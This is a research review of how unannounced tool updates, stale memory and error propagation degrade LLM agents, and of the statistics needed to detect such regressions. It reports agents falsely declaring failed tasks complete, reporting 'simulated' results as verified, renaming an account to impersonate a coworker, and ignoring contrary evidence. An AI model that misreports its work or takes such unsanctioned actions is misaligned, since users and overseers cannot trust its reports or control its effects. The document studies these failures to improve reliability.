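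The first row is the most striking, but perhaps also the least fair to the agents. In the earlier task, the user had told them what the number meant, for example that priority 4 was the highest. It was reasonable to rely on this because nothing in the second request, the definition or the documentation contradicted it. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this part of the study. The `guests` case is a clearer failure because the correct name was in the model's input.

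The agents rarely told the user that anything had gone wrong. When the documentation was complete, agents with out-of-date experience reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. When it was incomplete, they did so in 405 of 438.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With out-of-date experience and incomplete documentation, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, while the other four models succeeded in 2% or fewer. None of the six is among the strongest models available, and three are "Flash" models, a label suppliers commonly give to faster, cheaper versions. Stronger models may do better, but the study can't show this.

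### How agents stop checking

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first change in every run. In the main comparison, where the earlier task was still in the conversation, agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Instead, they copied their earlier call. They used the old field or value in 69% of runs where the definition listed the new one, and in 99% of runs where only the documentation described the change.

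An earlier call was enough to make agents keep using an old field. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent had not read any documentation, so the conversation contained no outdated instructions. The agents still repeated the old field in 61% of these runs. In one case, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that `duration_minutes` was no longer in the schema but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

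More out-of-date experience made the problem worse. Agents succeeded in 46% of runs after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Xu and colleagues think the agents may be imitating similar past actions, but have not established why the agents stop checking.

Success usually depended on whether the agent checked the stored result afterward. When the definition listed the new field or value, or the documentation explained the new meaning of a number, 97 runs made the old call and then read back what the service had stored, and the agent corrected the mistake in 94 of them. Of the 184 runs that made the old call without reading back the result, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash made the old call about as often as the other models but always read back the result, which explains its high scores.

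### When memory helps and when it harms

Liu and colleagues found that a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on edited MCP servers. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the two experiments differ in whether the agent could see the change. Liu and colleagues gave the agent current definitions that showed most of the edits, and the additional failures were mainly errors of planning and reasoning. A memory with no outdated calls could reduce such errors by helping the agent keep track of a long task. In *Experience Rot*, the agents remembered the exact call that had worked before, and the service's response did not reveal the mistake when they repeated it. The findings would directly contradict each other only if Liu and colleagues' module had also carried over calls from before the edits.

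Some tasks in *Experience Rot* required information from an earlier task, such as who was on the user's review panel. Agents without memory completed only 3% to 10% of them, so the paper doesn't show that memory is always harmful. The next table shows how often agents completed these tasks with different kinds of memory.

| Form of memory | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% |
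| Notes that the agent wrote for itself | 99% | 72% |
| The three most relevant entries from its notes | 96% | 76% |
| A reusable script with notes | 91% | 61% |

Agents did far better on these tasks with an out-of-date memory than with none. They nearly always remembered the right people or other content, and their failures came from how they entered it. Notes did less harm than the full conversation, perhaps because agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, while agents with the conversation did so in 2%. But 60% to 73% of the notes files also contained the old field or value.

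El Hattami and colleagues also found that stored web workflows lowered agents' success after an upgrade, unless each step was stored with its goal. In ProEvolve, a study cited by Xu and colleagues, records or summaries from earlier versions reduced the number of tool calls but didn't raise success, and lowered it in several settings. These results suggest that agents can rely on their memory of what a user wants for longer than their memory of how a tool works.

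### Reading back the result

Xu and colleagues tested several ways to help agents whose experience was out of date. "Calls" in the table means model calls per task. Without any of this help, agents whose experience was still valid needed 2.9 calls when the documentation was complete and 3.1 when it was incomplete.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls |
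|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| Same instruction next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Service returns the stored object after each change | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

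Telling the agents about the update hardly helped. An instruction to read the documentation worked only when it appeared next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Putting the same instruction in the system prompt made the problem worse. The agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final tasks, apparently because they treated the answer as already known.

Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked well with both kinds of documentation. It took more than twice as many calls as a run with valid experience, but this probably overstates how many calls it would add in everyday use, because some of the extra calls went to finding and repairing an error, which an agent with valid experience wouldn't need to do. The study didn't measure how many calls reading back results adds when nothing has changed.

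In Kraishan's study, by contrast, telling agents to check briefly whether each result was as expected made almost no difference. They noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Agents expect an "accepted" confirmation, so checking it against their expectations reveals nothing, whereas reading back the event, as the other instruction requires, shows that it has no participants. The studies also used different models, and Kraishan tested the instruction on only one model family.

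Reading back a result reveals a mistake only if the service shows the result clearly. The test services displayed priorities as words such as "Highest" and weekdays by name. If a service returned only the number 1, an agent could read it back and still misunderstand it. The agent must also act on what it sees. When the service returned the stored object automatically, 77 runs still failed, and in 59 of them the object showed the mistake but the agent didn't try again.

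The check also comes after the action, which is fine for a calendar entry but too late for some other tasks. If the refund agent reads back a payment and finds that it sent €180 instead of €1.80, the money is already gone. A trial call that changes nothing would be safer, if the supplier offers one.

Agents can also learn to check by example. When the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the result, 84% of agents copied this step and 88% of runs succeeded despite the change. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, only 30% read back the result and 46% of runs succeeded. Storing the check together with the call might therefore be a simple remedy, although the study didn't test this with saved notes. Tests that use histories written by researchers can also make agents look more careful than they are.

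### Code repairs that pass their tests

Checking a result helps only if the check covers what changed. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in programs that language models repair after a software upgrade. Their 73 tasks drew on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite. One change made Python's `sum()` function more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger. The program still ran without an error.

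For each task, the researchers ran every possible repair from a fixed menu of code fragments and used hidden tests to identify the wrong ones. A release check with typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the change described in the release notes reduced this to 6.5%, and the check still blocked 1.0% of correct repairs. The exact rates depend on the menu, but the extra input also helped on a larger one, where the share of wrong repairs let through fell from 27.8% to 4.5%.

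The researchers also let three models write whole programs. The next table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Passed with typical inputs | Passed with the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, made the fewest mistakes, but they were the hardest to catch. There were only 23 wrong programs, so this could be partly chance. Still, a check designed around one model's errors may not work as well for a better model.

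A model can also write the extra inputs. In the first test, GPT-5.6-luna saw the release notes and the requirements but not the program. Its inputs reduced the share of wrong repairs accepted to 7.0%. The researchers also asked it to mark inputs for which the old output was no longer required. Leaving those out raised the share to 15.7%, because the model had marked many that would have revealed the change.

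This kind of check relies on release notes that describe the change and on the old version of the software, which supplies the expected outputs. It would be harder to set up for web APIs, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about them. When a supplier updates a remote service without announcing it, an operator may have no release notes and, unless someone saved the old responses, no expected outputs.

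## How does one small change spread through a long task?

The simplest model of a long task has *n* necessary steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*. The agent completes the task only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Suppose an update lowers *p* from 0.99 to 0.97. In a 20-step task, the damage depends on how many steps the update affects and whether the agent repairs its mistakes.

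| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.99<sup>20</sup> | 82% |
| The update affects one step | 0.99<sup>19</sup> × 0.97 | 80% |
| The update affects every step | 0.97<sup>20</sup> | 54% |
| The update affects every step, but the agent repairs half of its errors | 0.985<sup>20</sup> | 74% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model can complete. A small loss can likewise greatly shorten them. When accuracy per step is 0.99, the chance of completing the whole task drops below one half at 69 steps, and when it is 0.97, this happens at 23 steps.

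*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never repair errors, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% survive. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they suggest that a silent change does harm both by causing an error and by giving the agent no error message that would prompt a repair.

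### Why the steps are not independent

A changed tool affects the same steps every time. Suppose one tool accounts for 2% of an agent's calls and always fails after an update, while every other call still succeeds 99% of the time. The average success rate per step is then about 0.97, and the formula predicts that about 55% of 20-step tasks will succeed. But if only one in five tasks uses that tool, calling it twice, those tasks always fail, the others still succeed 82% of the time, and the overall success rate is 65%.

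Retrying a failed task doesn't help if the task needs the broken tool, because it will fail on every attempt. If the errors were independent, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 55% to 79%. An operator who looks only at the average success rate could miss that one type of task has stopped working completely.

Steps also depend on each other within a run. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own errors. Models that reason before answering were less prone to this, but larger models were not. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult tasks may explain part of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the next one. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves.

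A single fault may make little difference to the outcome. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of a task agreed only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the agents' recovery rate, which fell to 39.9%.

### An incomplete list of trains

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, most of the stronger models scored lower after updates. One case shows how a small edit can affect a whole task. A user planning a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai asked the agent to check the high-speed trains on Wednesday morning and add them to a travel list. With the original tools, the agent called `get-tickets` directly, received the train listings for the two cities and got a perfect score.

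The update added a price filter to `get-tickets` and revised the description of its `fromStation` argument. Both versions accept a station's name or code, but the new description adds that another tool can look up the code. After the update, the agent looked up station codes first, then searched only for trains between the stations VNP and SHH. Its answer was incomplete, and its score fell to 5 out of 10.

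The new description didn't require the extra step, since a name was still valid. Once the agent had narrowed its search to one station in each city, the later steps could all work correctly and still produce an incomplete list. Rereading the saved list would only have confirmed that it contained what the agent had found. To discover the mistake, the agent would have had to compare its search with the request, which was about two cities rather than two stations. This is a single example, so chance may also have played a part.

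### A wrong record carried forward

In many tasks, an agent finds a record once and then acts on it several times. For example, it may look up an account, add a note, change the renewal date and email the owner. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested what happens when the agent starts with the wrong record. The study used simulated calendar, customer, document and ticket systems, and inserted a false note in the agent's history that named the wrong record as the one it had already identified. Eight models attempted 160 tasks each.

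| Safeguard | Actions on a wrong record | Steps with an unnecessary question | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Agent must keep the first record | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| Same model rechecks the original request | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Small second model rechecks the original request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

Without a safeguard, the agents used the right record throughout in 29.2% of tasks, despite the false note. Making them keep the first record tripled their wrong actions because they could no longer correct the mistake. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong actions rose from 52 to 442.

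Rechecking the request with a second model reduced wrong actions by 79%, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks than without a safeguard because they often stopped to ask a question instead. The recheck is therefore worthwhile mainly when a wrong action would be hard to undo.

A wrong record can also lead to other wrong records. If the agent looks up the owner of the wrong account, it gets the wrong person and may email that person. The lookup works correctly, so the agent has no reason to suspect the result.

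Even without an inserted false note, the agents switched from the right record to a wrong one in 18% of the tasks they had started correctly. In tasks with at least three actions, the error rate was 3% for the first two actions and 28% for the third. A model with the same *p* at every step can't describe this pattern, although the third action may also have been harder in itself.

An update to a search tool could cause the same kind of error, for instance by moving a different account with the same name to the top of the results. Rechecking the request may help here because it describes the right account. Rechecking would not help the refund agent after a switch from euros to cents if the customer's message never mentions the price.

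### Where errors entered 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, this fault appeared a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two thirds of the run.

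In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they never fully removed the error. They usually retried or made a new plan, which changed the next action but left the mistaken belief in place.

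These results don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the study included only failed runs and traced a fault that had reached the end of each. This excluded runs in which an agent used the evidence and recovered, so the results look worse than they are. Some of the failed runs did contain errors that the agents had repaired before a different error caused the failure.

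The annotations also came from a language model, Claude, and no human checked a sample of them. For the 88 runs in the larger collection, earlier human annotators had marked the step that decided the failure. Claude's starting point was within one step of the step they marked in 59% of those runs, though the two were not meant to match exactly.

Only 8 of the 95 faults began in a tool interface or the environment, so the study is better evidence of how errors persist than of how often changed tools cause them. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An agent that restarts and calls a tool whose meaning has changed would also repeat its error.

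### Do errors grow only in proportion to a task's length?

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about calls through the Model Context Protocol. They give each response a distortion score Δ between 0 and 1, which combines missing or wrong facts with a measure of similarity in meaning. The total distortion *D(T)* is the sum of these scores over *T* calls. The paper argues that this total grows linearly, with deviations of order √*T*, so that errors don't grow exponentially. Its main theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − η,

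$$D(T) < \mathbb{E}[D(T)] + (1+C)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}, \qquad C=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta B}$$

Here β describes how much of a response's influence remains from one step to the next, *B* is the largest number of later queries that one response can directly influence, and α limits how strongly a change in one response can affect later ones.

The linear limit follows from the definition, since a sum of *T* scores that are each at most 1 can't exceed *T*. It is also compatible with the exponential formula at the start of this section. As the number of steps grows, the expected number of errors rises linearly, while the chance of a run without any error falls exponentially. With 20 independent steps that each have a 3% chance of error, the expected number of errors is 0.6 and the chance of an error-free run is 54%. If a task requires every step to be right, the chance of an error-free run is the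 relevant measure.

The limit on deviations is also loose. Fan and colleagues estimate β at about 0.7. With that value, a single chain of calls (*B* = 1) and the largest allowed α (1), the 95% limit is larger than *T* for any task with fewer than 113 calls, so it rules out nothing for most of the tasks discussed so far.

The proof depends on three main assumptions. The product β*B* must be below 1, small changes in the input must not cause abrupt changes in the model's responses, and the effect of a difference between two otherwise identical runs must fade with each further step. The researchers tested the theory on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two tools, one for looking up facts and one for financial data. Over ten calls, total distortion averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B, below the calculated limit of 9.15. This is a fairly weak test because the total could not have exceeded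 10. Distortion also grew steadily in longer chains of up to 60 calls. The paper reports that "semantic weighting" reduces distortion by 80%, but this weighting is part of the distortion score, so the reduction doesn't mean the agents made fewer errors.

Both tools returned stored responses, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a tool changes. If the order company in the refund example switches to cents before a run begins, the theorem may still apply, but the average that distortion stays near will be higher. If the switch happens during the run, the assumption of fading influence fails, because the run will differ from an otherwise identical run without the switch at every later call to `get_order`.

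The assumption of stable responses is also doubtful, because a small edit to the text, from 45.00 to 4500, makes the agent pass the case to staff instead of paying. Fan and colleagues recommend checking the agent's information against an authoritative source about every nine steps. For the refund agent, that source would probably be `get_order` itself.

### When one agent's output feeds another

In systems with several agents, one agent's mistake can become part of another's input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, model this by comparing runs with and without an inserted error. They score how much the content of each agent's input and output changes, then estimate how strongly each agent passes the change on:

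$$\hat{x}_v^{\text{out}} = M_v A_v \hat{f}_v$$

For agent *v*, *f* contains the changes that come from the original error and from earlier agents, *A* describes how they combine in the agent's input, and *M* describes how much of the combined change appears in its output. In a simple chain, the shares that the agents pass on multiply, so if one agent passes on 60% of a change and the next passes on 50%, 30% reaches the end. When a change can reach the end by several routes, the model adds the contributions from each route.

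The researchers tested the model's predictions on three Qwen models and six ways of organizing agents, such as a sequence, a vote and a mesh. The predictions ranked the conditions well. Their average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. They were less accurate about the size of each effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

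Accuracy fell much more when more agents received the error. When all agents with access to the shared input received the same factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In the mesh, having many agents did not guarantee the smallest loss, and one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the error was shared.

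An update to a tool that every agent uses is probably more like an error they all share than a mistake by one agent. Several agents can outvote one that has read a wrong price, but voting won't help if they all got the wrong price from the same service. Adding agents is therefore a poor safeguard against a change in a tool they all share, unless some of them use a different source.

These experiments inserted errors into questions about facts and did not update any tools. The model also assumes that a larger change in an agent's input leads to a larger change in its output. This assumption may be wrong for some updates, because a very large error may be easier for an agent to notice than a small one.

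### Damage outside the agent

Some of an agent's errors exist only in its context, while others have already changed something in an outside service. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the context and the outside world as separate parts of the agent's state. A program can always remove a mistaken belief by cutting the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some changes in the outside world.

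Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Trimming the agent's context would remove its belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would keep its new name.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A mistaken refund fails at least the last condition once the customer has received the money. The shop can ask for the money back, but this is compensation, which makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state.

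Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They placed 203 above the lowest-risk class, and 115 of those (57%) in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. The exact share is uncertain because these are draft labels, and only 75 of 148 ratings matched when one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Even a reversible change can become harder to undo over time. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's.

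Few systems seem prepared for a small change that spreads through a long task. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works and found that only 27 included a way to roll back changes.

Retrying an action can cause more damage when the agent doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on tasks in which the service carried out an action but its confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of trials without this fault, but with it they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the call duplicated an action, such as a payment, in 53.3% of trials.

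When the fault occurred before the service had changed anything, retrying caused no duplicates in trials the agents could otherwise complete. Simple retries and more careful methods both mostly failed on the tasks tested when the fault interrupted a change partway through.

A common protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. Adding keys reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the twelve tasks used a service that checked them. In those three tasks, there were no duplicates and the agents always recovered.

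An update could create the same uncertainty without any network fault. If the payment company changes the format of its confirmation and the refund agent no longer recognizes it, the agent may pay the customer again. A key would prevent the second payment only if both requests carry the same key and the payment company checks it. Wang and colleagues warn that this can fail with agents, because the model writes each request anew, so a key derived from the text may change.

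## How can a changed environment be told from ordinary variation between runs?

Suppose the refund agent completes 80 of 100 test tasks in March and 70 of 100 in April. One of its tools may have changed, but chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in ten even if nothing had changed.

An operator can detect a changed tool without running the agent by repeating a saved call and comparing the responses, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues did in *ProbeID*. But this doesn't show whether the agent's results have suffered. To learn that, the operator has to run the agent many times and separate the effect of the tools from everything else that varies.

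### Sources of variation

| Source | How it can change a test result |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The model chooses its words partly at random |
| Inference | The computers that run the model round numbers slightly differently each time |
| Judge | A model that grades the runs may give the same run a different grade |
| Simulated user | A model that plays the customer may leave out a detail |
| Infrastructure | A test machine may run out of memory, or a service may respond slowly |
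| Unannounced change of model | The company that hosts the model may alter what runs behind the same name |
| Tools | A supplier may change a definition, a result or a side effect |

Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero should in theory make it always give the same output for the same input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this with three models and two agent programs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They ran each combination ten times at the usual temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts at a problem. The best and worst scores from ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

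Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens (pieces of text), then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the behavior that the operator wants to measure. With one of the programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly for this reason.

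*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the judge affects success rates on a benchmark of 258 scenarios with images and simulated users. When the same judge graded the same trajectories three times, the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for the two models tested. Replacing the judge made a much bigger difference, with Claude 4.5 Opus succeeding in 48.8% of scenarios according to one judge and 58.5% according to another. An update to a hosted judge could therefore look like a change in the agent. Failures by the simulated user also affect the measured success rate. GPT-5.4's rose from 41.5% to 45.8% when the researchers excluded scenarios in which the simulated user had failed.

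The machines used for testing can also change an agent's scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits, and the success rate was 6 percentage points lower. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and the scores differed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages.

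The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, but did not measure this. Anthropic recommends skepticism about differences below 3 points unless the setups match. If an operator moves the refund agent's tests to a larger machine between March and April, scores could rise enough to hide the harm done by an update.

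Operators who use a hosted model usually can't rule out a change in the model either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the model names and agent versions, but they point out that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. Their measurements of run-to-run variance therefore include the effects of any such changes during their tests.

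### How much of the variation is noise?

Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent may also get different results on the same task. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between tasks and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance between runs of the same task. An ICC of 1 means that an agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and an ICC near 0 means that nearly all the variance is between runs of the same task.

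Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They used all of GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark on finding and combining facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times.

| Questions | ICC, GPT-4o with search | ICC, GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | 0.561 | 0.774 |
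| GAIA level 2 (86) | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 0.735 | 0.496 |

The other six agents tested on FRAMES had values between 0.617 and 0.713. A deep research agent, run eight times per question, had values of 0.621 on GAIA and 0.664 on a larger set of FRAMES questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a low intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) as a sign of an unpredictable agent, but it can also mean that the tasks were about equally hard for the agent. On GAIA level 3, the published figures imply a variance between runs of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent, despite its lower ICC. It got only 6.6% of the answers right, so it was mostly consistent in failing. For an operator who repeats the same tasks before and after an update, the variance between runs is more useful than the ICC.

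The ICC also looks too high when there are few runs per task. GPT-4o's ICC on level 3 was 0.428 after two runs and 0.304 after 64. This happens because the researchers estimated σ<sub>b</sub>² from the tasks' average scores, and an average of two runs still contains a lot of run-to-run variance.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, separated the variance due to an agent's configuration from the variance between repeated runs. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies, and varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to verify answers, the time limit and the model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times per task. On the three tasks they pooled for this analysis, configuration explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt,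 and the other 54% was variation between runs of the same configuration. When they included runs that scored no better than a trivial answer, configuration explained 39.4%.

These shares depend on how different the configurations are. Some agents in this experiment received no extra information, and others received a complete recipe for the task. An ordinary tool update changes much less, so run-to-run variance would probably make up an even larger share of the total. The noise also differed between tasks, with agreement between repeated runs on whether the agent made a genuine attempt ranging from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement.

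Ma and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark three times and seem to have found far less noise, with standard deviations in success rate of only 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for KIMI 2.6. But each success rate is an average over 258 scenarios, so much of the variation between single runs cancels out. Three repetitions are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. A 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 7.6 points. For KIMI 2.6, regrading the same trajectories produced a larger standard deviation (0.79) than repeating everything, including the grading, which can only be due to chance.

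An agent's average success rate can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary between runs. In a test of *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, the success rate stayed between 17.3% and 18.7% over six runs, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it succeeded on quite different tasks each time.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in the success rate from *p*<sub>1</sub> = 80% to *p*<sub>2</sub> = 70%. At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. With 80% power, it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. Each version of the tools then needs about

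$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 290$$

independent runs, or 580 in total. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers this kind of calculation. Smaller changes require many more runs. A fall to 75% would take about 1,090 runs for each version.

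Tests with few runs can easily give the wrong ranking. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each agent 52 times with each of two models. The median standard deviation between runs of the same combination (0.0107 on their measure of quality) was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages (0.0095). In comparisons of three runs each, the weaker combination scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

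The figure of 290 assumes that every run is independent, such as one run on each of 290 different tasks. Repeating a few tasks many times gives less information about how the agent does on tasks in general. With *m* tasks and *r* runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr}$$

More runs of the same tasks reduce only the variance between runs, not the variance between tasks. If differences between tasks account for 60% of the total variance (an ICC of 0.6), 10 tasks with 29 runs each estimate the overall success rate about as precisely as 16 independent runs would. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice reduces the variance by a third and answering it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. Variants of one task, such as the same refund request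 in different words, cause a similar problem. When Miller took groups of related questions into account, the standard error on one benchmark was three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent.

An operator can avoid much of this by running both versions of the tools on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. A hard task then lowers both scores, and its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. With the same *m* tasks for versions A and B, the variance of the difference is

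$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{m}$$

The covariance is large when the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If an update lowered the chance of success by the same amount on every task and the ICC were 0.6, pairing would reduce the number of tasks needed from 290 to about 116. The reduction would usually be smaller, because an update is likely to affect some tasks more than others.

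Once the runs are paired, repeating tasks helps more because much of the remaining variance is between runs of the same task. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this noise typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons of models. An operator with only 50 suitable test tasks can therefore still gain a lot by repeating each one with both versions.

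With one run per task and version, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the two versions got different results. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks succeed only with the old tools and 8 succeed only with the new ones:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|20 - 8| - 1)^2}{20 + 8} \approx 4.3$$

This is above 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Comparing results task by task also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a group of tasks, while a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. In a test of an update, a large difference on one task could be due to chance, or that task could be the only one that uses the changed tool. Repeating the task with both versions would show which explanation is right.

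### Finding the cause

Comparing an agent's results from March and April can't show whether the tools caused a difference, because the model, the judge, the test machines and the traffic on the API may also have changed. A better test uses a snapshot of the old tools. The operator runs the same agent on each task with both the old and new versions, close together and in random order, so that a busy afternoon or a silent model update affects both versions about equally. Every run must also start from the same state, since a refund issued in one run could change what the agent finds in the next. If a clear difference remains, the tools are its most likely cause.

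When the model has also changed, the operator can test all four combinations. The success rates below are invented.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 70% |
| New model | 84% | 82% |

The tool update lowered the old model's score by 10 points and the new model's by 2, so no single number describes its effect. The 8-point difference between these losses is the interaction between model and tools. An operator who compared only the old model and tools with the new ones would see a rise from 80% to 82% and might conclude that the update was harmless.

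Experiments have found such interactions. Wiedmann and colleagues found that a longer time limit improved the largest model's results, while the smaller models finished more often but with lower scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced a model with a larger one from the same family, and one agent gained more than twice as much as the others. However, that agent's advantage was no longer clear when they scored the same programs on flights from a later year.

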